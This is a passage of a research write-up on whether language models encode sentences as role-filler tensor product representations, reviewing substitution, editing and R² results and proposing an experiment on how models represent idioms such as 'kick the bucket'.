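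The researchers replaced the model's vectors for all the variable parts of the input with role-filler encodings, in every layer, and then let the model produce the answer. The best encodings assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task. With these encodings, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop on arithmetic. Roles based on grammar did better than roles based on word order in the three language tasks, so the model encodes grammar, even though its vector for the full stop mostly doesn't.

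### Moving an adjective and withholding a pair

If a sentence's vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change only one part of the sentence. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time, and moving a relative clause 95.8 per cent. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent.

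Editing the vector of a word's own token was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a different position worked much less well without also editing the vectors of other tokens. Information about a word's identity therefore stays largely at its own token, while information about structure is spread more widely. For idioms, this suggests that the word can still be recovered from the token "bucket" even if the phrase's meaning is stored elsewhere.

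These edits could still work if the model had a separate symbol for every pair, such as "polite-in-the-subject". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they fitted the TPRs. For example, the training sentences might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the model's vectors for the two uses were unrelated, the fit could at best assign the new words to the empty positions at random. It would then be right with probability 1/n! for an example with n new pairs, or one time in six for three new pairs. The fits did much better than this for nearly all networks. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and transformers trained to interleave the letters of a list.

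The withheld pairs were new only to the fit. "Scientist" had surely appeared as a subject many times in GPT-OSS's training data. McCoy and colleagues cite other research in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A network could therefore have systematic vectors for the combinations it has learned and still fail on new ones. This matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to explain what people can do with new combinations as well as how they represent familiar ones.

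Role information is also easier to find in some parts of a model's vectors than in others. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could tell who acted on whom. Across three models, the classifiers were 97.5 to 98.9 per cent accurate when given the full residual stream, but only 57.3 to 58.7 per cent accurate when given the small part that researchers can translate directly into words. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These figures are for noun pairs the classifiers had trained on, and at the end of the sentence the classifiers did not generalize to new pairs.

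### What the fit explains and what it misses

Accuracy after substitution shows whether the important information survives, but not how much of the vector the TPR accounts for. Zhang and McCoy measured this with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always predicting the average vector. They used sentences like "the actor will see the chef" and roles for subject, verb and object. They tested three language models and three embedding models, which each produce one vector for a whole text.

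| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because nobody trained their full stops to represent sentences.

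They also show that TPRs would explain why several common methods for studying networks work, including the vector analogy. If "the actor will see the chef" minus "the actor will see the poet" gives nearly the same result as "the nurse will see the chef" minus "the nurse will see the poet", both differences may be "chef" as object minus "poet" as object. Subtracting one difference from the other gives an interaction contrast of about zero, so a successful analogy and a small contrast are the same kind of evidence.

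Another method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies one feature, such as the subject, from a vector. Unbinding, which recovers a filler from a TPR, uses only linear operations, so a fitted TPR provides a ready-made probe for every role. For Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, the figures were 89.6 and 99.3 per cent.

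The variation that the fit misses is relevant to idioms because, apart from imperfect training, it must come from interactions, where one word's contribution depends on the others. Zhang and McCoy used every possible combination of their nouns and verbs, 29,645 sentences in all. There is almost no measurement noise, because a model running normally gives the same sentence essentially the same vector each time. Their TPR could also fit any contribution from each word in each position, because there were only 82 different words and each filler vector had at least 128 numbers. By this reasoning, interactions account for about 6 to 10 per cent of the variation in the embedding models and 26 to 36 per cent in the language models.

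These are large shares for sentences as plain as "the actor will see the chef", though they may not reflect what affects the model's behaviour. McCoy and colleagues note that some numbers in a language model's vectors vary enormously without affecting its behaviour much, and such numbers can dominate R². Still, the vectors are clearly not exact sums, so a contrast above zero for "kick the bucket" would mean little unless it were larger than the contrasts for literal phrases.

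McCoy and colleagues consider two explanations for the imperfect fit. The departures from TPR structure could be noise that the model would work better without, or they could help it with the irregular parts of language. One result favours the first explanation, at least for full stops. Decoders trained only on GPT-OSS's own vectors reconstructed 71 per cent of the complex sentences correctly from its middle layer, and 96 per cent when given TPR encodings instead. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the decoders rely on a structure that the model's vectors follow only approximately and the TPR encodings follow exactly, which supports limitivism.

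Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. The TPR encoder receives the exact words and positions as input, so none are missing, while the model may have lost some words by the time it reaches the full stop. The comparison also measures only how well the words can be recovered. A departure that makes the word "bucket" harder to recover could still be useful if it encodes that somebody died.

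### Why plain sentences leave idioms open

McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple program could perform every task they studied without error. They leave tasks that are only partly systematic, which include most uses of natural language, for future work. Their fillers were either fully present or absent, and they suggest extending the method to the blends of partly present fillers in Gradient Symbolic Computation.

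Adding idioms to their existing tasks would not be enough. To turn "Alex kicked the bucket" into the passive, a model only has to put "the bucket" first and "Alex" last. Neither this task nor reconstructing the sentence requires the information that Alex died or that the passive sounds odd. A TPR could therefore score 100 per cent on thousands of idioms while leaving out every figurative meaning. The tasks need outputs that depend on the figurative meaning, such as a model's continuation of "He kicked the bucket because he was so".

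No published study appears to fit a TPR to a language model and then apply it to idioms. Liu and Neubig came closest by predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its halves. They covered only final layers, but the intervention studies suggest that models retrieve an idiom's meaning within the first few layers.

### A test on idioms

A better test would start with a grid of phrases. For "kick the bucket", the verbs could be "kick", "boot", "punt", "lift", "drop" and "shove", and the nouns "bucket", "pail", "tub", "basin", "crate" and "barrel". Only one of the 36 combinations is an idiom. The experiment would then have five steps:

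1. Write many literal sentences with these words, such as "She kicked the ball" and "He lifted the bucket", but never "kicked the bucket". Set aside some literal combinations from the grid, such as "shoved the barrel", as controls.
2. In each layer, rescale the model's numbers so that they vary equally, and fit a TPR with roles for subject, verb and object. Do this for the vectors at the object noun and at the full stop.
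3. Apply the TPR to "He kicked the bucket" and to the controls, and subtract its prediction from the model's actual vector. The remainder is the *residual*.
4. Compute the interaction contrast for the idiom.
5. Replace the model's vectors at the idiom with the TPR encodings, and measure how the probabilities of later words change.

If the residual is larger for the idiom than for the controls, the model's vector contains something that the separate words do not provide. But a large residual could also mean that the fit has a poor vector for "bucket". The contrast avoids this problem. With six verbs and six nouns, it is

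h(kick, bucket) − average of h(kick, other nouns) − average of h(other verbs, bucket) + average of h(other verbs, other nouns)

where h is the model's vector. Any mistake about "bucket" alone cancels, and so does the whole TPR, so the contrast is the same whether one computes it from the vectors or from the residuals.

The larger grid also makes the contrast less noisy. Suppose the residuals of literal phrases point in unrelated directions and have an average squared length of 1. With two verbs and two nouns, the contrast combines four of them, so its average squared length is 4. With six of each, the average is (1 + 1/5)², or 1.44. If the idiom adds an unrelated vector with a squared length of 2, the average rises from 4 to 6 in the small grid, but from 1.44 to 3.44 in the large one.

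Ordinary phrases have interactions too, and a formula from *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) could help to estimate them. It represents a phrase of two words a and b as

v_a + v_b + T(v_a, v_b)

where v_a and v_b are the word vectors and T is a correction that depends on both. As with verb tensors, the contrast over four phrases is then T(v_kick − v_boot, v_bucket − v_pail), which is usually small for near-synonyms. Researchers could fit T to literal phrases only and check whether the contrast for the idiom is much larger than it predicts.

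Even a very large contrast might reflect familiarity rather than meaning. "Wash the dishes" is a familiar phrase with an ordinary meaning, so a second grid with "wash", "rinse", "dishes" and "plates" would be a useful control. If the contrast for "kick the bucket" does reflect meaning, it should also point roughly from the vector for "He kicked the pail" towards the one for "He died", measured at the full stop.

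For a decomposable idiom, the fitted TPR makes a more specific prediction. If the model treats "pull strings" as "exploit connections", the contrast should be close to

W((exploit − pull) ⊗ r_V + (connections − strings) ⊗ r_O)

Literal sentences provide all four fillers, so no part of this formula needs to be fitted to the idiom. If the prediction works for "pull strings" and similar idioms, but no such division works for "kick the bucket", the model distinguishes the two kinds of idiom much as Nunberg and colleagues did.

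### Separating a phrase term from a later reader

The fifth step tests whether the model uses the extra information. It puts TPR encodings at the idiom's words in every layer, so later tokens can draw only on the separate words. If "old" and "sick" remain likely after "because he was so", the model must be able to combine "kicked" and "bucket" at those later tokens. If "old" and "sick" become much less likely, the figurative reading depended on something in the residuals. Adding the residuals back one layer at a time would show which ones matter.

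Knockouts and patching have not distinguished an added term for the phrase from a later stage that detects the combination of words, but a different edit could. This edit would subtract "bucket" as the object from the model's vectors for "He kicked the bucket" and add "pail" as the object, leaving everything else in place, including any extra term for the phrase. The table gives the expected results in a particular layer.

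| Encoding in that layer | Contrast at the idiom | Can unbinding recover "kick" and "bucket"? | Reading after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filler in place of the words | large | no | he died |
| The words and a term for the phrase | large | yes | he died |
| The words alone, for a later stage to combine | like literal phrases | yes | he kicked a pail |

A single model could match different rows in different layers. If it retrieves idioms early, it should match the last row in the first layer or two and the middle row after that. For a fair test, researchers would have to apply the edit in every layer from a chosen one onwards, or later tokens could still pick up "bucket" from an unedited layer. They would also have to check that the same edit works on literal sentences, because a failed edit would leave the figurative reading in place however the model encodes the idiom.

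The same data could show whether the idiom fits a less strict role-filler format. Researchers could put "kicked the bucket" into many sentences with different subjects, tenses and endings, and use half of them to estimate one extra vector for the phrase. If adding this vector reduces the residuals in the other half to the level of literal phrases, one stored filler is enough for the idiom. If the residuals stay large because they differ from sentence to sentence, one stored filler is not enough, and the model's encoding would need something more, such as separate terms for different contexts. That result would not show that every role-filler scheme fails.
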